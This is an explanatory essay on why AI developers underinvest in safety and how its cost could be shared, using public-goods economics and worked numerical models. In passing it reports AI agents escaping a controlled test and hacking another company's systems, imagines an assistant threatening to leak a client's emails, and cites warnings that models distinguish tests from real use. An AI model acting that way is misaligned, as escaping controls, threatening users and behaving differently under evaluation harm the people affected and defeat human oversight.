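# Sharing the cost of safety among competing AI developers

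## Why one developer's safety work benefits its rivals

A few companies train the most capable AI models, and many more adapt those models for particular uses. These companies compete for customers but share a risk. A serious accident with one company's model can injure people who never used it, bring new regulation on the whole industry and put customers off similar products. The testing, safeguards and research that make such an accident less likely cost money, and the company that pays for them gets only part of the benefit, while the rest goes to the public and its rivals. This raises the questions of how much safety work each developer (any firm that trains or adapts AI models) should do, who should pay for it, and whether it is efficient to put more of the cost on larger firms.

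Few writers on AI have directly asked why one developer's safety work benefits its rivals. Most of the theory comes from public economics, the study of taxes and public spending, and from the economics of pollution, where "abatement" means costly effort that reduces a shared harm. Safety work is the equivalent of abatement for AI developers. What economists have proved about factories and power stations applies to these developers only by analogy, unless someone has derived it again from a model of AI firms.

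### Some terms from economics

Suppose two shops stand on a dark street. A lamp would cost $60 a year to run and would bring each shop $40 a year in extra trade. Its light is a public good because it benefits both shops whether or not they paid, and one shop's use of it leaves no less for the other. Each owner would like to free ride, enjoying the light while the other pays for it. If each decides alone, neither buys the lamp, since spending $60 to gain $40 is a loss. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither owner can do better by changing their decision, given what the other is doing.

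If the two owners split the cost at $30 each, both would be $10 better off, so leaving the street dark is not Pareto efficient. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change can make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Once the lamp is up, every split of the $60 is Pareto efficient, even one in which a single owner pays everything, because changing the split helps one owner only by hurting the other. Pareto efficiency therefore does not determine who should pay.

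Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. A developer probably runs the easiest safety tests first, so after nine tests at $10,000 each, the tenth might cost $25,000. Its marginal cost is then $25,000. The natural unit of safety effort is an amount of risk removed, since two developers with equal safety budgets can do quite different amounts of safety work.

### Three kinds of safety work

Safety work varies in how much it benefits rival developers, and the case for sharing its cost depends on how much they benefit.

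Published research and tools spread most widely, since any rival can use them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer in comparisons, dates from a 2017 paper. Firms have refined the method a great deal and it remains central to current systems, as Trout notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, suspects that developers do too little of the more exploratory research. Developers pay a fixed cost for such research before they make any sales, while much of the return goes to competitors. Economists find this more often with algorithms and other intangible assets than with tangible ones. Accident reports also benefit rivals, on a smaller scale. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that the organisation that discloses an incident takes the public-relations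 risk alone, while everyone who learns from it benefits.

A safeguard on a developer's own model, such as a filter that stops it from giving weapons instructions, protects only that model, and rivals cannot use it. Rivals still benefit because they avoid the consequences an accident would have had for them. The public benefits more, because most of the victims would have been members of the public, many of whom had no dealings with the developer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of software that estimates the risk posed by defendants before trial, where bias is more likely to harm the accused than the buyers of the tool. They expect companies to underinvest in preventing harms like this because what society suffers does not become a cost to the company.

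Some safety work mainly benefits the developer's own customers. A model that invents fewer facts and refuses fewer harmless requests is a better product, so the developer recovers the expense through sales, and its rivals may even lose by it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The provider's safety training benefits every firm, while a firm's own extra training benefits only that firm. In the paper's equations, a firm's profit falls when its competitors' costs fall, so part of what one firm gains from a safer chatbot comes at the expense of the others. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates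 capture only part of the gain from its work.

Tsoy derived this result directly for AI firms, so applying it to them requires no analogy. But joint profit is not the same as the public interest, and the model covers only routine errors, not catastrophes.

### Who takes the blame for an accident

The claim that rivals gain from a developer's safeguards rests largely on how customers react to failure. If a model cannot repair a client's spreadsheet, a rival can show that its own model can, and the client switches. But suppose a model working as an office assistant threatens to leak the client's emails. A rival may believe that its own model would never do this, but it will struggle to prove it, because such behaviour is rare in any model. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million uses without one. Laboratory tests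 also cannot fully establish how a model will behave outside the laboratory. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Without proof that a rival's model is safer, a cautious client may well give up on AI assistants altogether.

Capability failures are also easier to recover from than safety failures. If an AI product fails to fix a client's spreadsheet, the client can try another product, but a severe enough accident may leave no chance to try again.

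If an accident at one developer also drives customers away from its rivals, developers would probably be fairly willing to share safety methods. They would probably also spend too little on safety, because each pays the full cost of its own work and gets only a fraction of the benefit.

Some evidence suggests that people generalise from one AI system to others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two preregistered experiments. In the first, with 720 participants, immoral conduct by one chatbot lowered people's moral opinion of that chatbot and of chatbots in general. Misconduct by a human assistant also lowered opinions of human assistants as a group, but the paper concludes from both experiments that people judge AIs more harshly than humans when one of them does wrong. These moral judgements may not lead people to stop buying AI products.

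*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites an estimate that Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal caused other German carmakers reputational damage equal to 34.6% of their annual US sales. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to these carmakers, but this only partly offset the damage from general distrust, leaving a net loss of 23.5%.

The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX are at most a weak counterexample, because Boeing's later loss of market share is weak evidence of what customers thought of Airbus. The 737 made up 48% of combined deliveries of the 737 and Airbus's competing A320 family in 2018, 9% in 2020, after the crashes, and 31% in 2024. The same figures imply that Airbus delivered 626 of these aircraft in 2018, 446 in 2020 and 602 in 2024, so its share grew because Boeing delivered fewer aircraft, not because Airbus delivered more. Boeing could not deliver the MAX at all for most of the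 period up to December 2020, and the pandemic cut demand for all manufacturers.

Trout prefers the comparison with nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a public and regulatory backlash hurt the profits of the whole American industry and slowed its expansion. Operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging evidence about both began to come out, other owners pressed for a settlement, and the two companies settled. Trout concedes that there had been no AI accident on that scale by late 2025.

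A smaller case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September. It found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. With a sample of that size, the three-point rise may be chance. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned publicly that month over fears for humanity's survival, so the poll cannot isolate the effect of the breach, and its questions did not distinguish between companies. On the whole, the evidence suggests that some blame spreads to rivals, with Volkswagen the best-measured case, but no one knows how large the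 effect would be for AI.

Sceptics of the argument also object that much of what developers call safety work is ordinary product improvement. One example is calibrating refusals, which means training a model to decline dangerous requests without declining harmless ones. Retail customers do not care whether a model cannot do a task or will not, so a rival can quickly demonstrate its advantage and win them over by fulfilling a request that the other model refused.

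This is right about refusals, since work on them pleases a developer's own customers, but it does not settle the question for rare and severe failures. Trout makes a similar distinction. Consumers can compare everyday reliability through public benchmarks and reviews, but a business that deploys a model widely has far more trouble foreseeing the consequences, and nobody can compare products on accidents that have hardly ever happened. The agents' break-in to another company's systems was not caused by a miscalibrated refusal, and it harmed a company that had not been choosing between chatbots. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples included biased decisions, so he infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. This is weak evidence because it depends on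 opinion and question wording, but it supports the same distinction.

### An early statement of the problem

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, explained in 2019 why these incentives might all fail at once for AI. In their account, the market would be enough if companies and customers both knew how safe a product was and customers paid more for a safer one. But customers cannot assess a complex AI model, developers cannot measure its risks well, and much of the harm falls on outsiders. In older industries, liability law and regulation compensate for such problems, but both looked weak for AI.

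Competition then produces what they call a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all developed carefully, but each expects to gain by cutting back on safety, partly because it would reach the market sooner. They compare this to pollution. They also observe that some collective action problems between companies, such as price wars, are good for everyone else, so a company's wish to escape one is not by itself a reason to help it. But when companies cut back on safety, the public loses as well.

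Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot from mutual restraint, lose little if a rival fails to reciprocate, gain little by cheating, and all suffer if everyone cheats. Shared blame contributes to the last condition, because if one firm's accident drives customers away from all of them, every firm loses when all are careless. They do not derive this argument from a formal model. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and for much of the analysis they treat companies as caring only about profit, though they do not believe this is true.

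### Secret methods and shared capabilities

A developer can keep a safety method secret, so safety work does not always fit the description of a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and several other institutions, uses the standard term "club good" for something that its owner can withhold from others but that is not used up by use, such as a satellite network. An unpublished safety method is a club good available only to its developer. Patents and trade secrets can keep it that way for a time, although Blomquist and colleagues expect most advances to influence the whole field eventually.

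Developers have reasons to keep safety methods secret. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online forum post, suggests that a company may hold back important safety research until the public cares more about the subject and publication would do more for its reputation. But if the developer uses a secret method to prevent an accident with its own model, its rivals still avoid the fallout.

The other difficulty is that some safety work also makes models more capable. A reader commenting on *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that developers can share safety research with each other for free. But the same discussion also mentions scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check themselves. These methods also help developers build stronger models, so publishing them gives rivals a commercial advantage. Blomquist and colleagues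 call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox" and warn that developers may exploit it by describing capability research as safety research.

They do think that some work separates cleanly, including tools that detect harmful content, tests of safety properties, plans for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms, but not research on alignment (getting a model to pursue what people intend) or improvements in reliability. Shared blame for accidents should therefore make developers most willing to share tests, monitoring tools and incident plans. Before sharing the rest, a developer has to weigh the lower risk of a rival's accident against the help it gives that rival in the market. Computing power and specialist researchers are also scarce, so a project that uses them leaves less for others, even when its findings are open to all.

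### Collective duty and the leading developers

Blomquist and colleagues see merit in describing safety as a public good. The description explains why markets supply too little safety, because the company that pays for it shares the benefits with others. It gives governments an economic reason to coordinate and to spend public money. It also allows for an actor with enough at stake to provide the good alone, whatever others did. The paper suggests that great powers might do this for AI safety by setting and enforcing standards that serve their own interests.

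The main concern in the paper is that calling AI safety everyone's duty may ease the pressure on the leading developers and the states that host them. People now tend to regard safety as the job of those actors, who have most of the power to act on it. Companies might also invest less if others expected them to bear the costs and give away the results. Poorer countries have a separate grievance, since safety requirements could slow their development in response to risks that arise mostly elsewhere. Climate negotiators answered the same complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The paper recommends no policy, and its sixteen authors do not all endorse every point in it.

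The tension is real politically but less serious economically. When one resident buys a lamp for a dark street, they do the other a favour, because neither of them caused the darkness. A developer that puts safeguards on its own model is reducing a risk it created, so it is more like a factory filtering its own smoke. The cleaner air is a public good in the sense that everyone downwind breathes it, but that doesn't mean the neighbours owe the factory an equal share of the filter's cost.

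## What developers spend when each decides alone

A factory that pays for its own filter stops improving it once a further improvement would cost more than it is worth to the factory, however much the neighbours would gain. Economists model pollution abatement this way, and with a few lines of algebra the model can be applied, by analogy, to AI developers.

### A model with three developers

Each developer i chooses an amount of safety effort, a_i, measured in units of risk removed. The total effort of all developers is A. Each unit of A is worth b_i to developer i, no matter who did the work, because it lowers the chance of an accident that would make developer i lose customers or face regulation.

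The effort costs developer i an amount c_i·a_i²/2. Because of the square, each extra unit costs more than the one before, as with safety tests when a developer runs the easy ones first. The marginal cost at effort a_i is c_i·a_i. A high c_i describes a developer that finds risk reduction expensive, perhaps because it employs few specialists. The developer's net payoff is therefore

b_i·A − c_i·a_i²/2.

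A little more effort brings the developer b_i per unit and costs it c_i·a_i per unit. It carries on while the cost is below the benefit and stops when the two are equal, at c_i·a_i = b_i. Its effort is then

a_i = b_i/c_i.

This is the developer's go-alone level. When every developer is at its go-alone level, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

This example has three developers, called Large, Medium and Small. Its numbers are made up, and the payoffs can be in any unit of money, such as millions of dollars.

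| Developer | Benefit per unit of total effort (b) | Cost parameter (c) | Effort (a) | Cost of its effort | Gain from total effort | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 46.5 | 28.5 |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 23.25 | 21 |
| Small | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 7.75 | 7.625 |

Total effort is 7.75. Large gains 6 × 7.75 = 46.5 from it and spends 18, for a net gain of 28.5. Small spends almost nothing and gains 7.75, nearly all of it from work that the other two paid for.

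This total is too low even for the developers themselves. If Small added a tenth of a unit, it would spend another 0.12 and gain only 0.1, so it doesn't. But the three developers together would gain 1 from it. The efforts that maximise their combined payoff, the joint optimum, are therefore higher than the go-alone levels. The table omits what the public would gain from a lower risk. The model also leaves out any race to release products first, which could change how much a developer gains from careful work.

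### Why Large does most of the work

Large does 6 of the 7.75 units of effort, or 77 percent, and pays 18 of the total cost of 20.375, or 88 percent. It receives only 60 percent of the benefit, because each unit of effort is worth 6 to Large and 10 to all three developers combined.

The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in the 1960s as the "exploitation" of the great by the small. In his simplest case, everyone can buy the shared benefit at the same fixed price. The member with the most to gain buys as much as it wants, which is already more than anyone else would have paid for, so the others contribute nothing. In the example, Small and Medium do contribute because their first units of effort cost them next to nothing, but the developer with the most to gain still bears a disproportionate share.

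Large's burden comes partly from its size and partly from its ability to remove risk more cheaply than the others. If all three developers had a cost parameter of 1, their efforts would be 6, 3 and 1. Large would do 60 percent of the work, equal to its share of the benefit, but pay 78 percent of the total cost, because each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The rest of the imbalance comes from Large's cost advantage.

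Olson regretted the moral overtones of the word "exploitation" and said that no moral conclusion followed from the logic alone. His caution matters for AI developers because Large has the highest net payoff of the three, and a developer with more users may also create more of the risk, which the model does not include.

He also doubted that bargaining would change much, because a large member that cuts its contribution to punish a small one hurts itself more. The running example only partly supports this. If Large cut its effort from 6 to 5, it would lose 6 in benefit but save 5.5 in cost, a net loss of 0.5, while Small would lose 1. Large would lose more than Small only if it cut its effort by more than 2 units. Still, any cut leaves Large worse off, so Small has some reason to doubt a threat to make one.

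### Crowding out

None of the three developers responds to what the others do. The formula for Large's effort contains only Large's own benefit and cost. If a charity paid for 2 more units of risk reduction, the total would rise from 7.75 to 9.75 and all three developers would make the same effort as before.

Economists call it crowding out when contributions from one source lead others to cut their own. This doesn't happen in the running example because the benefits are linear, so each unit of effort is worth 6 to Large no matter how much has already been done. Real safety work may well be different. If early work deals with the most likely accidents, later work is worth less, and a developer has less reason to contribute when its rivals have already made the industry fairly safe.

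For example, two neighbours share a garden. One has $60 to spend and the other has $45. Each wants to keep as much money for private purchases as the two together spend on the garden. The richer one therefore puts in $25 and the poorer one $10, so the garden gets $35 and each neighbour has $35 left.

If the richer neighbour has to give the poorer one $5, the richer one cuts their contribution to $20 and the poorer one raises theirs to $15. The garden still gets $35 and each neighbour still has $35 left, so the transfer changes only how much each one contributes.

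Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that this holds much more generally, even when people have quite different tastes. Economists call it the neutrality theorem. The proof adds up the contributors' budgets. Each contributor's private spending depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good. In the garden example, each neighbour's private spending equals the amount the garden gets, G. Their joint $105 must therefore cover G three times, once for the garden and once for each neighbour, so G is $35. Moving money between the neighbours doesn't change G, because G depends only on their total income.

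The theorem holds only if there is a single public good that everyone can buy at the same price. Everyone who gains or loses money must also already be a contributor, and nobody may lose more than they were contributing. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended the result and showed that larger redistributions do matter, because they change who contributes. The poorer neighbour would stop paying for the garden if made to give $15 to the richer one. The richer neighbour, now with $75, would contribute $37.50, so the garden would receive slightly more money than before.

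Government spending crowds out private payments by the same logic. If the government taxes each neighbour $5 and spends the $10 on the garden, the neighbours cut their own payments by exactly $10. If a stranger gives $15 instead, the neighbours cut their payments by only $10 between them, so the garden gets $40 instead of $35. The gift makes them better off, and they spend part of that gain on the garden.

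In the laboratory, the neutrality theorem predicts group contributions reasonably well and individual contributions less well. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment where unexpected transfers between group members left the total contribution unchanged, although individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts. Relaxing the theorem's assumptions weakens it further. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality depends on contributors ignoring any effect they have on the relative prices of private goods. Barbieri and Malueg find that when people have private information, crowding out can be partial, complete or more than complete.

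Neutrality also bears on Olson's claim. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) write that neutrality leads to the exploitation of rich countries by poor ones. This happens in the garden example, where the richer neighbour starts with $15 more than the other, pays $15 more, and ends up no better off. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove that contributors with the same tastes always end up equally well off, however unequal their incomes. They also cite a finding that in a large group only the richest member contributes. If the same held for AI, the many small firms that adapt other companies' models would leave the shared part of safety to one or a few leaders.

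But Warr's theorem is a poor guide to AI developers, mainly because they do not all pay the same price for risk reduction. In the running example, Small's costs climb four times as steeply as Large's. A profit-seeking company also does not behave like a household dividing its income between flowers and groceries. If Large gave Small 2 units of money, neither would change its effort, since the benefits and costs of effort would be the same as before. Total effort would stay at 7.75, as the theorem would suggest, but Large's payoff would fall to 26.5 and Small's would rise to 9.625, whereas the gift in the garden made no difference to anyone.

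### A provider and the firms that build on its model

Crowding out also occurs in Tsoy's model of AI companies, published in October 2026. The model has one provider and several competing firms, such as the travel agencies. The provider first decides how much safety data to train on, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Next, each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the firms compete for customers.

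A firm's own data fits its task, so every item counts in full. The provider's data is more general. An amount n of it is worth only n^ρ to each firm, where ρ (the Greek letter rho) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the data transfers. Each firm then adds

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

Here k_m is the firm's target, the total amount of data at which one more item would cost the firm as much as the accidents that item would prevent. Under this formula, a firm adds to the provider's data until the total reaches k_m, and adds nothing if the provider has already supplied that much.

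Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is one half, so the provider's data counts as its square root. These illustrative numbers do not come from the paper.

| Provider's data (n) | Worth to each firm (√n) | Each firm adds (k*) | Total for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

When the provider goes from 2,500 items to 10,000, every chatbot stays exactly as safe as it was, and the firms save money by adding less data of their own. More work by the provider makes the chatbots safer only after the firms have stopped adding data.

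We can use the same numbers to see why the provider may do too little. Suppose there are ten firms, collecting an item of data costs a firm 1 and the provider 0.05, and the provider's fees equal half of what its work saves the firms. The provider then does best by collecting 2,500 items, which cost it about 125 and save the firms about 500, so it receives about 250 in fees. If it collected 10,000 items, its fees and its costs would both be about 500, and it would have nothing left.

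For the industry as a whole, however, 10,000 items would be better, because the total cost of the same level of safety would fall from about 625 to about 500. The firms could pay the provider for the extra work and still save money, but each negotiates its fee separately, so the payment isn't made. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. In this range, the problem wastes money without making anyone less safe. If the provider's work already exceeds the firms' targets, though, any shortfall in that work makes every product less safe.

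Competition between the firms works in the other direction, because part of what a travel agency gains from a safer chatbot is lost by its rivals. In Tsoy's equations, with ten firms and a substitutability of one half on a scale from 0 to 1, a cut in one firm's costs is worth four times as much to that firm as to the whole industry. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of the remaining avoidable accidents, a firm deciding alone would aim for 100 units of data where a group maximising its joint profit would aim for 50.

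If we also count what customers gain as buyers, the best target in this example rises to about 97, so the firms are hardly overspending. Competition can also reduce safety work in the model, because having more firms leaves each one with less profit and a lower target.

In the running example, Large, Medium and Small all gain when one of them does more for safety, because an accident at one hurts the others. In Tsoy's model, an accident at one travel agency does not hurt the rest and, if anything, helps them. Tsoy's model is probably the better fit for bad advice about a cancelled booking, and the running example for severe accidents.

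Tsoy also considers making the provider legally liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, nobody's safety investment changes, because the provider recovers the expense through higher fees. The same could happen with cost shares, so the company the law names may not be the one that ends up paying. Adding new liability can raise investment, but it also lowers profits, which weakens the incentive to invest. The net effect depends on how much safety work can reduce the new liability.

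The paper leaves out catastrophic risk because its equations describe errors that become rarer smoothly and predictably as safety data grows. Its solution also assumes that the avoidable cost of accidents is small compared with the profits at stake, and an accident that could bankrupt a company or kill large numbers of people breaks that assumption. The paper's main welfare measure also excludes direct harm to customers, though an appendix adds it, and the model omits harm to people who never used the product. So the result that competition pushes safety above the industry's optimum should not reassure anyone about rare disasters.

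### Safety work paid for from outside

A September 2026 argument applies similar reasoning to charities and independent researchers. AI companies do safety work until it stops being profitable, so if a charity funds something that a company would have produced itself a few months later, the company saves the money and safety ends up about where it would have been.

The argument includes a political version of the same effect. Small, visible accidents alarm companies, governments and the public, which leads to more safety work. The break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer gave companies a much stronger commercial reason to invest in safety. Outside work that prevents such accidents may therefore remove the pressure that would have produced similar work anyway. On this view, charities do more good by funding what companies would not, such as ambitious research that may not succeed, political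 advocacy, or ways to verify an international treaty.

The expected amount of crowding out depends heavily on the model. In Tsoy's model, the firms fully offset the provider's work by cutting their own, until they do none. In the garden example, a stranger's $15 displaced $10. In the running example, outside effort displaces nothing. The September argument is presented as simplified and does not measure how far companies actually cut back, so it gives a reason to ask what a company would have done anyway but little basis for estimating the answer.

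Crowding out is a danger when a charity does a developer's work for it, but a free testing tool can make the developer's own work cheaper. If such a tool halved the cost parameter of all three developers in the running example, their efforts would double to 12, 3 and 0.5, and the total would rise from 7.75 to 15.5. Small firms can also use a published method that they would never have developed themselves.

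Letting warning signs appear means accepting accidents that hurt people, even if they also teach a lesson. The argument applies only while AI systems are too weak to take control from people, because after that point people may have no chance to respond to a safety failure. Even under this argument, some companies may spend more on preventing the worst outcomes than commercial incentives alone would justify, and it matters whether the people doing safety work inside companies care about those outcomes.

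### What developers actually spend

None of the main developers appears to publish a total for its safety spending that outsiders could compare with the others'. The available estimates count people, computing power or publications, and each leaves out a lot.

In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. The companies had declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed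 119 of them.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It tried to count generously, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, but it probably missed staff whose public profiles do not mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, and Anthropic added that it spread safety work across its main teams. Their complaint is plausible, since an engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards is easy to leave out. But none of the three supplied a better number, and a company that wants outsiders to believe its staffing is higher could publish the count. xAI did not respond.

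The definition was also broad. It covered making models follow human values, keeping them secure, and preventing them from worsening users' mental health, so the headcount combines people whose work protects outsiders with people whose work mainly improves the product.

Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic devotes between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources, depending on the task, to safety monitoring. The figure comes from Anthropic itself. It cannot be compared with the 3.4 percent figure, because that is a share of staff at four companies and monitoring is only one part of safety work.

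Publications give a third kind of estimate. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collects 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, the most recent from 2025, and uses a language model to judge from each title whether the work concerns safety. This method can track changes in what a company chooses to publish, but it is a poor measure of spending, because a short post counts as much as a year-long project and companies don't publish some of their safety research. Judging by title can also misclassify work, especially when the same research makes a model both safer and more capable.

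The model measures effort by the amount of risk removed, which even exact budgets would not show. In the running example, Large pays 88 percent of the bill and removes 77 percent of the risk, while Small pays 0.6 percent and removes 3 percent. Judging the three by spending would therefore overstate Large's contribution and understate Small's. Checking whether real developers stop where the formula predicts would require knowing what each gains from a safer industry and how much risk its next dollar would remove. The public figures for 2025 and 2026 include neither.

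## The equal-marginal-cost rule: who should do the safety work

At the go-alone levels, one more unit of risk reduction would cost Large about 6, Medium 3 and Small 1. If Large did a little less and Small a little more, the three developers would get the same safety for less money. Removing the same 7.75 units costs least when Large removes 4.43, Medium 2.21 and Small 1.11, which brings the total cost down from 20.4 to 17.2. So developers who decide alone do too little safety work and also divide it wastefully.

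### The cheapest way to reach a given total

Suppose the three developers agree on a total of 17.5 units and split it equally, at 5.83 units each. Marginal cost is c·a, so it is 5.83 at Large, 11.67 at Medium and 23.33 at Small. If one unit of work moves from Small to Large, Small saves 21.33 and Large spends another 6.33. The total stays at 17.5 units, and the combined cost falls by 15.

The same step works for any two developers whose marginal costs differ. If the higher marginal cost is m₁ and the lower is m₂, moving a small amount of work d from the first developer to the second saves (m₁ − m₂)·d and leaves the total amount of work unchanged. A division with unequal marginal costs therefore cannot be the cheapest. Moving work lowers the first developer's marginal cost and raises the second's, so the saving shrinks to zero when the two are equal. The only exception is a developer whose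 first unit of work would cost more than everyone else's last unit, and that developer should do none of the work.

At a common marginal cost m, Large does m units, Medium m/2 and Small m/4, which add up to 1.75m. For a total of 17.5, m must be 10, so Large does 10 units, Medium 5 and Small 2.5. This costs 50 + 25 + 12.5 = 87.5. The equal split costs 119.1, or 36 percent more for the same safety.

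The proof assumes that marginal cost rises with effort and that removing a unit of risk is worth the same whoever does it. If one expensive testing facility could handle any number of tests, doing all the testing there may be cheaper.

### How much work to do in total

The $60 street lamp was worth buying because both shops enjoy the same light, so their benefits of $40 each add up to $80. The economist Samuelson set out the general mathematics in 1954, in a theory that he traced back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. Under Samuelson's condition, the supply of a public good should grow until the cost of one more unit equals the sum of what that unit is worth to everyone. For the three developers this means

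c_i·a_i = b_L + b_M + b_S = 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 for every developer i.

When each developer decided alone, the right-hand side contained only that developer's own benefit. Now the right-hand side is the same for all three, so their marginal costs are equal, and its size determines their total effort. At this joint optimum, their efforts are 10, 5 and 2.5, and their combined payoff is 30.4 (53 percent) higher than when each decided alone.

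Maximising the combined payoff makes sense if developers can freely pay each other, because those who gain can then compensate those who lose. For instance, Small's effort rises tenfold, so whether it gains overall depends on who pays for that effort. Without such payments, an outcome can be Pareto efficient even if marginal costs differ.

The two conditions also hold in Tsoy's supply chain. In the earlier illustration with ten travel agencies, the industry did best when the provider collected 10,000 items of safety data. At that point, one more item saves each agency 0.005, or 0.05 across all ten, which equals the item's cost to the provider.

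The developers gain less from cooperating if later safety work is worth less than earlier work. *Side Payments or Exemptions* (Sheeran, 2006) applies the same two conditions to climate treaties. In the simplest example, two identical countries would cut emissions by two thirds of a unit if each decided alone, and by four fifths if they cooperated. Cooperation raises their combined net benefit by only 3 percent. The three AI developers gain far more, largely because each unit of safety in their model is worth as much as the one before.

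Sheeran criticises the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, on both conditions. It exempted developing countries from compulsory cuts, so most of the cuts took place in richer countries, where they cost more, and the total cut was too small. If Small were similarly exempt, Large and Medium could still remove 17.5 units between them, but the total cost would rise from 87.5 to 102.1.

### Counting the public

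The joint optimum leaves out the public, which bears much of the harm from accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have even less reason to prevent that harm when it is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace.

Suppose each unit of risk reduction is worth 10 to the developers and another 90 to the public. The common marginal cost should then be 100, and each developer's effort should be ten times as large.

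| | Go-alone | Equal effort | Joint optimum | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large's effort | 6 | 5.83 | 10 | 100 |
| Medium's effort | 1.5 | 5.83 | 5 | 50 |
| Small's effort | 0.25 | 5.83 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Total effort | 7.75 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 175 |
| Total cost | 20.4 | 119.1 | 87.5 | 8,750 |

A perfect agreement among the developers would thus provide a tenth of the safety work that society needs, because the developers receive a tenth of the benefit. In this model the two fractions are always equal. The figure of 90 is invented. If the public gained only 10 per unit, the agreement would provide half of the safety work that society needs.

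The developers would not agree to the social optimum on their own, because they would spend 8,750 and get back 1,750, while the public gained 15,750. Someone acting for the public would have to require the work or help pay for it.

Raising public money has its own cost. Bergstrom (1993) points out in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* that Samuelson's condition holds if taxes do not distort people's choices, but real taxes do. For example, if raising 1 in tax cost the economy 1.25 and the government paid for all the work, the work should stop at a marginal cost of 80 and a total of 140 units.

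In this example, getting the total right matters much more than dividing the work well. Splitting 17.5 units equally wastes 31.6, while stopping at 17.5 units when society needs 175 forgoes a net benefit of about 7,090. A government that knows little about individual developers' costs but has good reason to think the public stakes are large should focus first on the total.

### Equal spending and equal budget shares

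Under the rule, the last unit of risk each developer removes costs the same, though their total spending may differ. If each of the three instead spent 29.2, a third of the joint-optimum bill, together they would remove 16.9 units instead of 17.5, and Small's last unit would cost twice as much as Large's. The loss in risk removed is slight here, but it would grow if the developers' costs differed more.

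The rule also does not imply that every developer should spend the same share of its budget on safety. At the joint optimum, Large, Medium and Small spend 50, 25 and 12.5 respectively, which would be equal shares only if Large's budget were twice Medium's and four times Small's.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project (August 2026), includes an equal-share rule. Every leading developer would have to use at least a set share of its computing power ("compute"), for example 25 percent, for safety research whose results it publishes. The percentage would be the same however good a developer is at safety research. But a developer could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations, so some of the work could move to people who do it better. The rule's main attraction is that auditors can measure compute but not risk.

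### Prices, taxes and tradable obligations

A planner who applied the rule directly would need to know every developer's costs, which developers might misreport. A regulator can avoid this problem by paying all developers the same fixed amount for each unit of risk removed. Each developer then removes risk until the next unit would cost more than the payment, so their marginal costs end up equal without the regulator needing to know each developer's costs. A tax on each unit of risk left in place gives the same incentive, because removing a unit saves the tax.

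This works almost perfectly in the running example. But each developer also benefits from its own effort, so it continues until its marginal cost equals the price plus its own marginal benefit. With one price for all, Large's marginal cost ends up 5 above Small's. A payment of 5.57 per unit would bring total effort to 17.5, but the work would cost 90.7 instead of 87.5. At the social optimum, marginal cost is about 100, so the gap of 5 matters little and the waste is 0.04 percent of the total cost.

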